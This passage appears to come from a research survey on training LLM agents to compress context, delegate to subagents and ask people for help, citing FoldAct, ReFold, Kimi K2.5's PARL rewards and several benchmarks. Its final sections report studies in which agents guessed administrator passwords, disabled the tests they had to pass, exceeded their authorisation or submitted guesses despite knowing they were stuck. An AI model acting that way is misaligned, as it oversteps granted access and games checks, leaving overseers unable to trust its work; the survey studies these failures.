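FoldAct calculates the loss for summary tokens separately, because they might make up only a tenth of the tokens and would otherwise supply only a tenth of the training signal. It adds 0.2 to the reward for a summary that a successful run used, and subtracts 0.2 for one written before there was any information to summarise. A consistency loss trains the model to behave more like it would with the full history when it has the summary instead. *RECAP* also compares behaviour in these two cases. To save time, the training code uses only a random half of the turns.

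In the run without the consistency loss, the model began producing long repetitive text after step 50, and training collapsed at step 173, while the run with the loss stayed stable. This single comparison shows that collapse can happen but gives little evidence of how often. Sun and colleagues used no such loss and report no collapse, but they trained for only 50 steps. The consistency loss also slowed training from about 98 seconds per step to about 934, though training on the full context at every turn was slower still, at about 4,847 seconds. The effect on accuracy was mixed. With the loss, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones rose from 34.9 to 38.5 per cent on HotpotQA but fell from 33.3 to 32.9 per cent on PopQA, another set of questions.

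### Masking, and folding without training

Very simple code offers an alternative to all this training. In observation masking, the harness replaces old tool outputs with placeholders and keeps the agent's own messages. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) compared masking with model-written summaries on software tasks. With Qwen3-Coder 480B, the agent solved 54.8 per cent of tasks using masking and 53.8 per cent using summaries. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 35.6 and 36.0 per cent, but masking led by five percentage points when the model's reasoning mode was on. Masking was consistently the cheapest option. These general-purpose models had no special training in summarising, so the result is strong evidence against using prompted summaries but leaves open whether trained ones would do better.

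A later paper, *ReFold* (Su, Tian and colleagues, 2026), disputes the claim about cost. It compared six ways of managing context on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks with a budget of 16,000 tokens. Masking repeatedly alters old text as outputs age, so the server has to reprocess history that it could otherwise have reused. The rate of reuse was 23 per cent with masking, compared with 84 per cent for an untouched history. The lost reuse cost 5.1 cents per task, or 31 per cent of masking's total, which implies that masking cost about 16 cents per task, compared with 11.4 cents for summarising. Summarising was also the only method that always stayed within the token budget, because the others let the agent's own commands and reasoning pile up.

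ReFold folds context without training. It prompts the model to add two short fields to every reply: one line on what the current step does, and a list of recent steps whose output it no longer needs. Every three steps, the harness replaces the listed steps with their one-line descriptions and replaces repeated file contents with a pointer to the first copy. The harness also keeps the complete history, so the agent can restore anything removed by mistake. MemAct has no such safeguard, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it may delete information that matters only later.

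Su and colleagues tested ReFold with two Qwen3.6 models on 50 tasks from each of five benchmarks. Compared with keeping the full context, ReFold changed the number of solved tasks by between −1 and +3 and cut token use by 18 to 60 per cent. The models identified finished steps well enough to make these savings, and did so because they were prompted to. That seems to conflict with the failures of o3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 a year earlier. One possible reason is that the models are newer. Another is that ReFold prompts the model about old steps in every reply, whereas MemAct's tool is optional and a model can fail to use it.

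ReFold was not compared with a model trained to fold, so its results cannot show that such training is pointless. Even with ReFold, the harness still had to summarise an average of 3.3 times per task under a tight budget of 16,000 tokens, down from 5.0.

### Reliability across repeated runs

Most of these experiments report average success, which can conceal a loss of consistency. In *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran each task three times and used two measures. Pass@3 is the share of tasks the agent solves at least once. Pass^3 is the share it solves all three times, which is the measure that should matter to a user who gets only one attempt. If an agent attempts ten tasks and solves five in every run, four in only one or two runs, and one never, its Pass@3 is 90 per cent and its Pass^3 is 50 per cent.

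On 90 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, Pass^3 fell much faster than Pass@3 as the researchers made the context window smaller and compression more frequent. Part of this pattern is arithmetic. If an agent solves a task with probability $p$ in each independent run, then

$$\text{Pass@3} = 1 - (1-p)^3, \qquad \text{Pass\textasciicircum 3} = p^3$$

When the chance of success on each attempt, $p$, drops from 0.9 to 0.7, Pass@3 falls only from 99.9 to 97.3 per cent, while Pass^3 falls from 72.9 to 34.3 per cent. Anything that makes an agent somewhat less dependable would produce this pattern. The result is still evidence against the idea that compression made certain tasks impossible and left the rest alone, because both measures would then have dropped by about the same amount.

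On a separate set of 168 AppWorld tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna's average success rate fell from 84.1 per cent with its full history to 78.6 per cent with prompted compression. Pass^3, which measures success on all three attempts at a task, fell from 78.6 to 68.5 per cent. The average run grew from 12.1 to 17.0 steps, apparently because agents had to look up information missing from the summaries again.

To find out which compressions did harm, Min and colleagues also restored the state of the apps at 197 points where compression had occurred. From each point, they let the agent continue nine times with the original context and nine times with the compressed one. Compression made the rest of the run longer in 151 cases, usually by a few steps, but it cut the success rate by more than 50 percentage points in only 11. Even in failed runs, most compressions had not measurably reduced the chance of success.

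### What the choice of moment adds

If a few badly placed or badly written summaries cause most of the damage, a model that could postpone them would gain a lot. But Min and colleagues did not train their agents to fold. They used the harmful cases to rewrite the summary prompt and left the token limit that triggers summaries unchanged. Pass^3 on AppWorld rose to 79.8 per cent, slightly above the result with the full history. On a customer-service test, the new prompt recovered less than half of the loss. Much of the harm attributed to a fixed trigger may therefore come from what the summary omits.

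Zhang and colleagues tested timing most directly by comparing MemAct, which learns when to update its memory, with a rule that forces an update every five turns. Each row below covers 200 tasks and gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Questions per task | Learned timing | Every five turns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.0 | 67.2 |
| 4 | 59.1 | 58.1 |
| 6 | 57.0 | 55.7 |
| 8 | 54.3 | 51.6 |
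| Average | 59.1 | 58.2 |

Learned timing did worse than the five-turn rule on the shortest tasks and better on the longer ones, where its lead grew to 2.7 points. This is what we would expect if timing matters more when there is more to forget, but the gap is small enough that chance could explain much of it. Learned timing also used about 17 per cent more tokens. If the researchers imposed the five-turn rule only during testing, the comparison is biased towards learned timing, because the model had not trained on the five-turn schedule. A model given the same training but no memory tool scored only 39.3 per cent on eight questions, so being able to discard context at all helped far more than choosing when to do it.

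The Context-Folding experiments allow a rougher comparison. With the same window size and plain GRPO, folding beat summarising only when the window filled by 4.0 points on research (six questions) and 1.4 points on programming (seven tasks). But timing can't explain the whole difference, because the folding agent also kept its main thread word for word, while the other agent worked from a summary of everything. FoldGRPO added another 5.3 and 1.6 points by penalising poor use of branches.

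On this evidence, letting the model decide when to fold adds at most a few points over a well-run fixed trigger, mainly on long tasks that divide into separate parts. It may help more by avoiding the occasional disastrous summary, which would barely change an average over many tasks. To test this, researchers would need to run a trained folding agent and a fixed trigger with equally good summaries several times on the same tasks and compare their Pass^3.

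## How models are trained to delegate to other agents

An agent that folds its context works on one subtask at a time and waits for each to finish. With delegation, several agents can work at once, so the agent in charge also has to divide the job, write the assignments and combine the results. The fullest public account of training a model to do this concerns Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The company's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* traces the idea to June 2025, when an employee was programming Kimi to collect daily stock-market information. At the hundredth line of if-else code, she realised that she was writing a multi-agent system by hand. The company reasoned that if a model could already use tools on long tasks, it might also learn when to split up the work and what to hand over.

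### One trained agent among frozen ones

*Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) calls its method Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL). The orchestrator can search the web, open pages and run code itself. It also has one tool that creates a subagent, with a name and system prompt the orchestrator writes, and another that assigns a task to a subagent. The subagent works in its own context window and returns a single message.

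Training updates only the orchestrator. The subagents run on fixed checkpoints saved earlier in the model's training, and the training code treats their messages as observations, like search results. Training starts with small subagents to save computation and moves to larger ones later.

The Kimi Team froze the subagents for two reasons. First, the final answer is a poor measure of each subagent's work, because it can be right even when some subagents failed and wrong even when some did well. For example, if one of ten subagents returns a wrong date and the orchestrator notices because another has the right one, training all the agents on the final reward would reinforce the mistake. Second, training is less stable when agents learn together, because they keep changing one another's environment, as Sang and colleagues warned. The drawback is that frozen subagents do not learn to write clearer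 reports, so the orchestrator can only learn to work around their faults.

Moonshot AI taught Kimi K2.5 to delegate in large part through its choice of training tasks. Some tasks require a wide search through many independent sources, and others a deep search in which several lines of reasoning come together at the end. Others involve analysing long documents or downloading large numbers of files. The prompts never tell the model to work in parallel, but an agent working alone would struggle to finish these tasks within the limits on steps and tool calls. The launch post, *Kimi K2.5*, describes this as a bottleneck that "makes sequential execution impractical".

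Such tasks give a model good practice in delegating but less in recognising when delegation is a waste, because it can learn that only from tasks it does better alone. The Kimi Team does not disclose how many of those it included.

### A reward with two temporary parts

The orchestrator's reward has three terms:

$$r_{\text{PARL}} = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

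The last term, $r_{\text{perf}}$, scores the solution to the task. On its own, it can lead to what the Kimi Team calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator does everything itself. Early in training, the orchestrator divides work badly, so it may do better alone. Training then makes delegation rarer, and the model never gets enough practice to improve. The term $r_{\text{parallel}}$ prevents this by rewarding the creation of subagents.

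The orchestrator can earn that bonus by starting many subagents with nothing useful to do, which the Kimi Team calls spurious parallelism. To discourage it, the team adds a reward, $r_{\text{finish}}$, for the share of assigned subtasks that subagents complete.

Some invented numbers show how the terms interact. Suppose the orchestrator succeeds in 50 per cent of attempts when it works alone and in 40 per cent when it delegates. With $r_{\text{perf}}$ alone, the average rewards are 0.50 and 0.40, and training favours working alone. Now let both coefficients be 0.2, let $r_{\text{parallel}}$ be 1 whenever the orchestrator delegates, and let subagents finish 80 per cent of their subtasks. Delegating then earns

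$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.40 = 0.76$$

on average. K2.5's training algorithm compares each attempt with the mean reward of several attempts at the same task, so it would now make delegation more likely.

The team reduces both coefficients to zero over the course of training. If they stayed at 0.2, the orchestrator would keep delegating even when that made success less likely. Once they reach zero, delegation increases the reward only if it improves the result within the step limit.

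This reduction matters more because $r_{\text{finish}}$ is a weak safeguard. A subagent with a trivial assignment will complete it, and the Kimi Team does not explain how training judges completion. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 84 papers, benchmarks and systems, describes $r_{\text{parallel}}$ as a reward for real speed-up over working alone. But the Kimi Team calls it an "instantiation reward", which suggests that the orchestrator earns it for creating subagents whether or not they save time.

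The Kimi Team does not disclose the starting values of the coefficients or the schedule for reducing them. It reports that accuracy on the training tasks and parallel work both rose during training. If parallel work kept rising after $\lambda_1$ had reached zero, that would be good evidence that the model delegated because delegating helped. But the team does not say when the bonus ended, and it reports no run without the two extra terms.

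### Critical steps

To limit how long an agent may work, PARL counts critical steps. The idea comes from parallel computing, where the longest chain of operations that must follow one another determines the running time. A rollout consists of $T$ stages. In each stage, the orchestrator either uses a tool itself or launches a group of subagents that run at the same time:

$$K = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big( m_t + \max_i n_{t,i} \big)$$

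$K$ is the number of critical steps, $m_t$ is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage $t$ (usually one), and $n_{t,i}$ is the number subagent $i$ takes in that stage. Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to launch three subagents, which take 5, 8 and 12 steps. The stage has $1 + 12 = 13$ critical steps, although the agents take $1 + 5 + 8 + 12 = 26$ steps in total.

If the orchestrator divided the same work more evenly, into 8, 8 and 9 steps, the stage would take only 10 critical steps. Splitting the 5-step assignment would not shorten the stage, because it can't end until the slowest subagent finishes. Training under this limit therefore teaches the orchestrator to balance the assignments.

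Counting critical steps does not teach the model to limit total work. A fourth subagent that spent 12 steps on something useless would raise the total to 38 steps but leave the critical steps at 13. The PARL reward has no term for total work either, though the Kimi Team rewards saving tokens elsewhere in its training. Users pay for the extra work. Moonshot AI says a swarm task costs roughly several times as many credits as an ordinary agent task.

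### What the swarm achieved

The Kimi Team tested K2.5 alone and as the orchestrator of a swarm, with subagents that were also based on K2.5.

| Benchmark | Single agent (%) | Swarm (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideSearch | 72.7 | 79.0 | 6.3 |
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 78.4 | 17.8 |
| In-house Swarm Bench | 41.6 | 58.3 | 16.7 |

WideSearch requires an agent to gather many pieces of information from different sources. Its score, item-level F1, combines the share of returned items that are correct with the share of correct items the agent found. (Elsewhere in the report, the team gives the single agent's score as 72.8.) The in-house benchmark covers open web research, mass downloads, reading more than 100 documents and writing texts of over 100,000 words. The team designed those tasks to reward splitting up the work, so a large gain on them is unsurprising.

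The swarm also reached a given score on WideSearch 3 to 4.5 times as fast as the single agent. As the target score rose from 30 to 70 per cent, the single agent's time grew from about 1.8 to over 7 units, while the swarm's stayed between 0.6 and 1.6. The Kimi Team calls the swarm's time near-constant, although the top of that range is more than two and a half times the bottom.

Moonshot AI reports that critical steps fall by a factor of 3 to 4.5, and derives the same range for the saving in time. The two savings match only if the provider can run all the subagents at once without slowing any of them down. The launch post also claims an 80 per cent cut in running time, a factor of five, in internal evaluations, but doesn't name the tasks.

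### A single agent that manages its context

The single agent in that table could not shorten its history. If a task outgrew its window of 256,000 tokens, the Kimi Team counted the attempt as a failure. A swarm mostly avoids this problem because each subagent has its own window and reports only its conclusions. Part of the swarm's lead might therefore come from better context management, which a single agent could get in other ways.

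On BrowseComp, the team tested this with a rule called discard-all. Whenever the history passes a token threshold, the harness deletes it and the agent goes on without it. With this rule, the single agent scored 74.9 per cent. About 80 per cent of the swarm's advantage had disappeared:

$$\frac{74.9 - 60.6}{78.4 - 60.6} = \frac{14.3}{17.8} \approx 0.80$$

The remaining 3.5-point lead is based on one run of each system. Discard-all is also one of the crudest ways to manage context, so an agent trained to summarise or fold its context might narrow the gap further.

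The swarm could also do more work. Its orchestrator was limited to 15 steps on BrowseComp, but each subagent had up to 100, so ten subagents could make 1,000 tool calls between them. The Kimi Team does not compare total calls. The last 3.5 points may therefore reflect more searching rather than a better division of labour.

The team reports no WideSearch result for a single agent with context management, and its single agent on the in-house benchmark probably had none either. This matters most for the in-house tasks, because a hundred long documents can easily overflow a 256,000-token window. Most of the 16.7-point gain may come from runs that would have succeeded with a simple context reset.

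The time saving is the more certain result, because a single agent cannot work on ten things at once, however well it manages its context. Moonshot AI reports that the swarm needed about 40 per cent fewer critical steps on BrowseComp than an agent with baseline context management.

The published figures compare a model with subagents to one without them, so they combine the benefit of having the tools with the benefit of having learned to use them. To measure how much the model learned from PARL, the team would have had to give the same two tools to K2.5 as it was before PARL.

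### Larger swarms in Kimi K2.6

Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, raised the maximum number of subagents from 100 to 300 and the number of tool calls in one task from 1,500 to more than 4,000. Moonshot AI attributes the model's abilities to PARL but gives no new training details, and the claimed speed-up is still 4.5 times.

A higher maximum is weak evidence of how well the model delegates. In one of the company's examples, a user wants the top three creators in each of 100 YouTube niches, and the swarm assigns the niches to separate subagents, a division of work already laid out in the request. A task whose parts are hard to identify or depend on one another would be a fairer test of judgement.

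The company also reports that the swarm raised accuracy on BrowseComp from 15.9 to 33.3 per cent. It does not explain why both are far below the 60.6 and 78.4 per cent in the K2.5 report, so they can't be used to measure K2.6's progress. Zhang adds that researchers have hardly studied whether an orchestrator trained with teams of one size can manage much larger ones.

### Which decision deserves the credit

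A single agent's rollout is a sequence of steps, while a swarm's rollout branches each time the orchestrator launches subagents and rejoins when it combines their answers. Zhang represents the swarm's rollout as a graph, called the orchestration trace, whose nodes are events such as creating a subagent, sending a message or returning a result. Credit assignment then requires dividing one final reward among all these events.

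Freezing the subagents greatly reduces the number of decisions that share the reward. If an orchestrator takes 15 steps and each of its ten subagents takes 100, only the orchestrator's 15 steps are trained, out of 1,015 in total.

The decision to delegate raises a harder problem. What training would ideally measure is how much delegation changes the expected reward $R$ from the same situation:

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid G_{\le t}, \text{delegate}] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid G_{\le t}, \text{do not delegate}]$$

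Here $G_{\le t}$ is the trace up to that moment. A rollout shows only the result of the choice the orchestrator made. Comparing all rollouts with delegation to all those without it would be misleading, because orchestrators may delegate more often on hard tasks. Delegation would then look harmful even where it helped.

Running the same task several times solves part of this problem. All the attempts start from the same prompt, so if some delegate at the first step and others don't, that decision can be compared fairly. By the tenth step, the attempts probably have different histories, which makes a fair comparison harder. The comparison also needs examples of both choices, and after serial collapse no attempts delegate. This is another reason to use $r_{\text{parallel}}$, which keeps delegation common enough to test whether it works.

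Researchers could measure more cleanly whether delegating helps by saving the state of a task when the model decides whether to delegate, then continuing from there several times with delegation and several times without. Min and colleagues did this for context compression. For delegation it would take a lot of compute, because every continuation might launch dozens of agents. Zhang found no training method that estimates the value of the option an orchestrator did not choose.

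When subagents learn too, training must also divide the credit among them. If all receive the same reward, an agent that contributes nothing gets as much as the one that found the answer. Zhang describes several remedies. Dr. MAS calculates advantages for each agent separately, because ordinary GRPO became unstable with several agents. C3 estimates how the result would have changed if an agent had sent a different message. SHARP uses the Shapley value from game theory, which is an agent's average contribution over all the orders in which the team could have formed:

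$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

$N$ is the set of $n$ agents, and $v(S)$ is the reward that a smaller team $S$ would earn. Suppose agent A alone would succeed 40 per cent of the time, agent B alone 20 per cent, and both together 80 per cent. A adds 0.4 if it joins first and 0.6 if it joins second, so its share is the average, 0.5. B's share is 0.3. Ten agents can form 1,024 possible teams, so SHARP has to estimate the values from samples. The Shapley value also assumes a fixed team, but in a swarm like Kimi's, the orchestrator decides during the task which agents exist. Zhang regards extending the Shapley value to changing teams as an open problem.

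### Other trained orchestrators

Puppeteer, another system in Zhang's survey, also freezes the subagents and trains only the orchestrator. It focuses on choosing which agent gets the next piece of work and trains a central critic to judge those choices, whereas PARL relies on its extra rewards and the limit on critical steps. WideSeek-R1 trains the lead agent and its subagents together for broad searches. ParaManager lists tools and subagents together as possible actions, so the orchestrator can call a tool directly if a subagent would add nothing.

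Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, describe two more orchestration systems. AOrchestra's orchestrator, which was trained by imitation, creates a new subagent after the previous one has finished. Uno-Orchestra, which aims to delegate selectively, adds a reward at each step for output in the right format. Feng and colleagues object that such rewards mainly check compliance and don't identify what went wrong when a subagent ran into trouble.

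POrchestra addresses a weakness in designs like AOrchestra, where the orchestrator sets a subagent's goal, background information, tools and step budget at the start and cannot change them until the subagent finishes. A subagent that lacks an essential tool may waste dozens of steps. In POrchestra, a subagent can pause and send the orchestrator a progress report, a request and supporting evidence. The orchestrator then changes the assignment or stops the subagent. The subagent's prompt encourages it to send these requests when it cannot solve a problem itself, so this behaviour is prompted rather than trained.

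Feng and colleagues compared these requests with fixed rules for consulting the orchestrator every 5, 10 or 20 steps, or when a subagent finished or met an error. When they removed tools from subagents at random, the system recovered with POrchestra in 92 per cent of cases, after an average delay of 1.67 steps. Frequent checks also helped subagents recover, but they used more resources and could interrupt useful work. On full tasks, letting subagents choose when to ask worked better overall than any of the fixed rules.

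The requests also provide training data for the orchestrator. Suppose it assigns a subagent to arrange a meeting but leaves out the calendar tool, and the subagent asks for it. In a method called On-Policy Orchestration Distillation (OPOD), the model that acts as orchestrator first judges whether its earlier decision caused the problem. If the user had changed the task in the meantime, the answer would be no, and the method would ignore the case. Otherwise, the model writes a short correction $h_t$, such as "include the calendar tool". Training then brings the model's choice without the correction closer to the choice it makes with the correction in view:

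$$\ell_{\text{OPD}} = \sum_{t \in F} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\ \|\ \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t, h_t)\big)$$

$F$ contains the decisions the model judged to be at fault, and $s_t$ is the information the orchestrator had at the time. The second distribution is a fixed target. A further term reinforces every decision in a successful run, so OPOD combines an outcome reward with criticism of particular assignments. This is risky because the model that made the mistake also has to diagnose it.

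### A controlled test of training

Feng and colleagues trained a small orchestrator, Qwen3.5-9B, and compared it with its untrained version in the same harness, a comparison the Kimi Team did not report. They tested both versions on GAIA and on GAIA2, a newer test in which the situation changes while the agent works. For example, a reply to an email may change the goal. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

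| Harness | Training of the orchestrator | GAIA | GAIA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOrchestra | none | 63.0 | 29.7 |
| AOrchestra | imitation | 70.1 | 39.1 |
| AOrchestra | imitation and outcome reward | 72.7 | 40.0 |
| POrchestra | none | 67.5 | 29.7 |
| POrchestra | imitation | 72.4 | 43.8 |
| POrchestra | imitation and outcome reward | 76.1 | 46.1 |
| POrchestra | OPOD | 77.9 | 49.2 |

Training with POrchestra made the small model a better orchestrator, raising its score by 10.4 points on GAIA and 19.5 on GAIA2. But 14.1 of the points on GAIA2 came from imitating expert runs, before the model learned from its own results. Some of that 14.1-point gain may have come from practice in writing assignments in the required form.

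The corrections added 1.8 points on GAIA and 3.1 on GAIA2 beyond what the outcome reward had achieved. Judging by the percentages, GAIA2 probably had 128 tasks, so 3.1 points would be about four tasks. Tracing a failure to one assignment is sensible, but these gains are weak evidence that it trains better orchestrators.

Changing the harness could matter just as much. Feng and colleagues also used Gemini 3 Flash, without further training, as both the orchestrator and the subagents. On GAIA2, it solved 39.8 per cent of tasks with AOrchestra and 53.9 per cent with POrchestra. A single agent in a ReAct loop solved 46.9 per cent, so delegating with fixed assignments did worse than not delegating. On GAIA, where conditions change less, AOrchestra solved 76.4 per cent and the single agent 69.1 per cent.

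### Which decisions the model makes

There is much less public evidence about OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Both companies sell products in which agents work in parallel, but as of 4 May 2026 Zhang had found no disclosure of whether either company trained its models to coordinate those agents. Anthropic has described how sixteen Claude agents built a C compiler of about 100,000 lines over roughly 2,000 sessions. That shows what the agents and their harness could do together, but not how the model learned its part. Anthropic later warned that Claude Opus 5 delegates more readily than earlier models, which suggests that the weights affect how often a model delegates, though the tendency could be a by-product of other training.

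In Kimi's case, the harness provides the two tools, starts the subagents, runs them at the same time and returns their messages. It also enforces step limits, which the Kimi Team set differently for each test. The orchestrator had 100 steps on both WideSearch and the in-house tasks, while each subagent had 100 on WideSearch and 50 on the in-house tasks. The user decides whether delegation is available by choosing Agent Swarm from a menu of modes. Within these bounds, the orchestrator chooses whether to create subagents, how many to create, what role and task to give each one, and what to do with their answers.

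K2.5's training tasks contained no instruction to work in parallel, but the harness used for testing encouraged it. The description of the tool for assigning tasks includes advice to launch several agents at once "whenever possible, to maximize performance", and the system prompt includes an instruction to complete tasks with the highest efficiency. This setup does not meet the standard set earlier for model-initiated behaviour, under which the tool should have a bare description with no advice on when to use it.

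One of the Kimi Team's showcase runs has the same weakness. The model received 24 hours of video from a computer game, in 32 files, and had to build a web page about it. It created a subagent for each file and later nine more to cut clips. Before creating the first group, it cited an instruction file's rule to use parallel subagents for videos of 25 megabytes or more, so a written rule prompted the first delegation. However, the model wrote the assignments and combined the results itself, and it did not cite the rule again when it created the other nine subagents.

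Methods for training an orchestrator to decide when to stop are the least developed. Zhang found none that explicitly trains it to judge whether another round of work is worth the resources it uses. PARL's outcome reward applies to the step in which the orchestrator gives its final answer, so the model can learn not to answer too early. But another round carries no penalty as long as critical steps remain, so training does little to teach the model when enough agents have already looked.

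The evidence is therefore strongest that training can teach a model how to delegate. Feng and colleagues show that, with the harness unchanged, training improves the tasks a model assigns and its use of the results. PARL trains those decisions directly. It also trains the decision whether to delegate, but nobody has published a test comparing K2.5 before and after PARL that removes the advice in the tool description and includes some tasks that one agent does better alone.

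## Whether models are trained to ask people before going on

A subagent that lacks a tool can ask its orchestrator and get an answer within seconds. An agent that asks a person may sit idle for hours, because the person may be busy or asleep. Training a model to ask people is also harder to arrange, since no developer can keep people on hand to answer questions in many thousands of rollouts.

### Three reasons to stop

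An agent may need to stop because it lacks information, because a choice belongs to the user, or because an action needs permission. Suppose a user asks an agent to clean up a customer database. The agent lacks information if nobody has said which date format the billing system expects. The user should choose whether the agent merges duplicate entries or flags them for review. The agent needs permission to delete old customers' records, even if it knows which records are old.

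The agent can sometimes find missing information without asking, for example by reading the billing system's code, but only the owner can give it permission, however sure it is that the owner would agree. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) builds a benchmark from 44 real cases in which agents went beyond what their instructions authorised. It treats exceeding the assignment as a harm in itself, even when an agent only adds a reaction to its own pull request (a proposed change to shared code).

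### When a question is worth its cost

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, model an agent that has a prediction and can either act on it or pass the decision to a person. Let $p$ be the probability that the prediction is right, $c_w$ the cost of acting on a wrong one, and $c_\ell$ the cost of the person's time. Acting costs $(1-p)c_w$ on average, so the agent should ask when

$$p < 1 - \frac{c_\ell}{c_w}$$

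Suppose the agent is 80 per cent sure of the date format, a wrong guess would take an hour to repair, and a question would take five minutes of the user's time. Guessing would lose $0.2 \times 60 = 12$ minutes on average, so the agent should ask, as it should whenever it is less than about 92 per cent sure. If a wrong guess took only ten minutes to repair, guessing would lose two minutes on average and the agent should go ahead. It should also go ahead if the question would pull the user out of a meeting and take 20 minutes.

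The rule works only if the agent's confidence is accurate. An agent that is right 80 per cent of the time but estimates its accuracy at 95 per cent would guess in the first case and waste seven minutes on average. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found overconfidence in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. The models also differed in how much certainty they required before acting. When the prompt stated the prediction's likely accuracy, GPT-5-mini tended to act above about 53 per cent, while GPT-5-nano, from the same family, tended to act only above about 91 per cent.

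### How outcome rewards discourage questions

Reinforcement learning for coding agents typically uses fully specified tasks, scores them with tests and has no person in the environment. If the model replies with a question instead of a tool call, the loop ends and the rollout scores 0, the same as for a wrong guess. This makes $c_\ell = c_w$, so the threshold is $1 - 1 = 0$ and the best policy is never to ask, however unsure the model is.

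Suppose a model makes a group of eight attempts at an ambiguous task. In two it stops to ask, and in the other six it guesses, twice correctly. GRPO then makes the lucky guesses more probable and makes the questions less probable, just as it does the wrong guesses. Questions become rarer with each update like this. Once no attempt contains a question, the model can no longer learn that asking helps, just as it can no longer learn that delegating helps after serial collapse.

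Adding a simulated user who answers every question, with no penalty for asking, creates the opposite problem. Then $c_\ell = 0$ and the threshold is 1, so the model should ask whenever it has any doubt. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) observed something similar in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*. When they left out the part of the reward that penalized bad questions, their model asked more and more questions that the user could not answer or would have had to research.

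This reasoning predicts that models trained to complete tasks will ask too little, but nobody outside the companies can check how far it explains the behaviour of commercial models. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) attribute coding agents' tendency to persist too long to this kind of training, but they tested finished models and did not vary the training.

### Guessing and persisting in current models

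For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the data company Scale AI took 300 programming and database tasks and removed three to five necessary details from each or made them unclear. One query, for example, asks for "quick pit stops" without saying how quick. Most of the gaps appear only once the agent has started work, and the agent can then call a tool named ask_human. The "human" is the model Llama-3.3-70B, which compares the question with a list of gaps and returns either the stored answer or the words "irrelevant question". The table gives the percentage of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts.

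| Model | Database, all details given | Database, must ask | Programming, all details given | Programming, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 67.3 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 67.3 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 84.7 | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 69.1 | 9.4 |

These scores exaggerate how rarely the models ask, because one unresolved gap is enough to fail a task. An agent with an 80 per cent chance of resolving each of four gaps would resolve all four only 41 per cent of the time. But the models also asked about far too few gaps. In the database tasks, GPT-5.4 resolved 23 per cent of them and Opus 4.6 resolved 61 per cent. No model reached 50 per cent in the programming tasks. Trinh and colleagues also found that in 45 per cent of the failures they classed as alignment failures, Opus 4.6 wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then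 submitted an answer instead of asking.

Chen and colleagues studied obstacles that only a person can remove. They broke the environment of otherwise solvable repair tasks, for instance by making the source folder read-only, and marked the step at which an agent had seen enough to know that it needed help. Across eight models, 98.6 per cent of these runs reached that point, yet 33.5 per cent continued until they had used all 80 steps. Some agents guessed administrator passwords or disabled the tests they had to pass.

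Chen and colleagues reduced this behaviour without any training by adding a tool called escalate_to_human, with instructions to use it for persistent problems that the agent could not fix. The share of runs that used up their budget fell from 34.0 to 6.7 per cent, and the share with a forbidden request after the evidence was available fell from 3.89 to 0.68 per cent. Much of the persistence therefore came from a harness that gave the agent no clear way to stop and ask. The weights still mattered, since Kimi K2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 improved greatly with the tool while Qwen3-Coder-30B hardly ever called it.

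A tool for asking questions helped much less in HiL-Bench, probably because the obstacles there are easier to miss. An agent soon notices a refused edit, but it can fill in a missing definition with something plausible and carry on.

### Training against simulated users

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained a conversational assistant, Llama-3.1-8B, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user. The simulated user had a hidden goal, such as a particular article or a working program. To score a reply, the researchers simulated the next few turns of the conversation and applied a reward to the whole:

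$$R^* = S - \min(\lambda \cdot \text{tokens},\, 1) + R_{\text{LLM}}$$

$S$ measures how well the final product meets the goal, the middle term penalises the amount of text the user has to read and write, and $R_{\text{LLM}}$ is another model's rating of how interactive the conversation was. A question produces nothing useful when the model asks it, so the training looks ahead and rewards a question for the better answer that follows. On programming problems, the pass rate rose from 9.3 to 13.0 per cent with one version of this training, compared with 11.0 per cent for a prompt that encouraged questions.

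To test whether the habit carried over, Wu and colleagues gave questions about short texts to a model trained only on programming help. It asked for clarification on 52.8 per cent of the ambiguous questions, up from 16.3 per cent before training, but also on 27.7 per cent of the clear ones, up from 9.6 per cent. Both rates roughly tripled, so the model had learned to ask more often without getting much better at telling when to ask.

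Sun and colleagues got better discrimination from an agent that uses tools. A language model rewrote precise task descriptions as vague ones, and GPT-5-nano, playing the user, could see the precise version. If that version contained the answer, the question counted as low effort. If the user could only reply "I don't know", it was medium effort, and if the user would have had to investigate, it was high effort. The reward had three parts:

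$$R = R_{\text{task}} + R_{\text{questions}} + R_{\text{preference}}$$

The part of the reward for questions added 0.05 if every question was low effort, and subtracted 0.1 for each medium-effort question and 0.5 for each high-effort one. The last part rewarded the agent for following the user's stated preferences, such as asking only at the beginning. Training also included the precise descriptions, so the model practised on tasks where it didn't need to ask.

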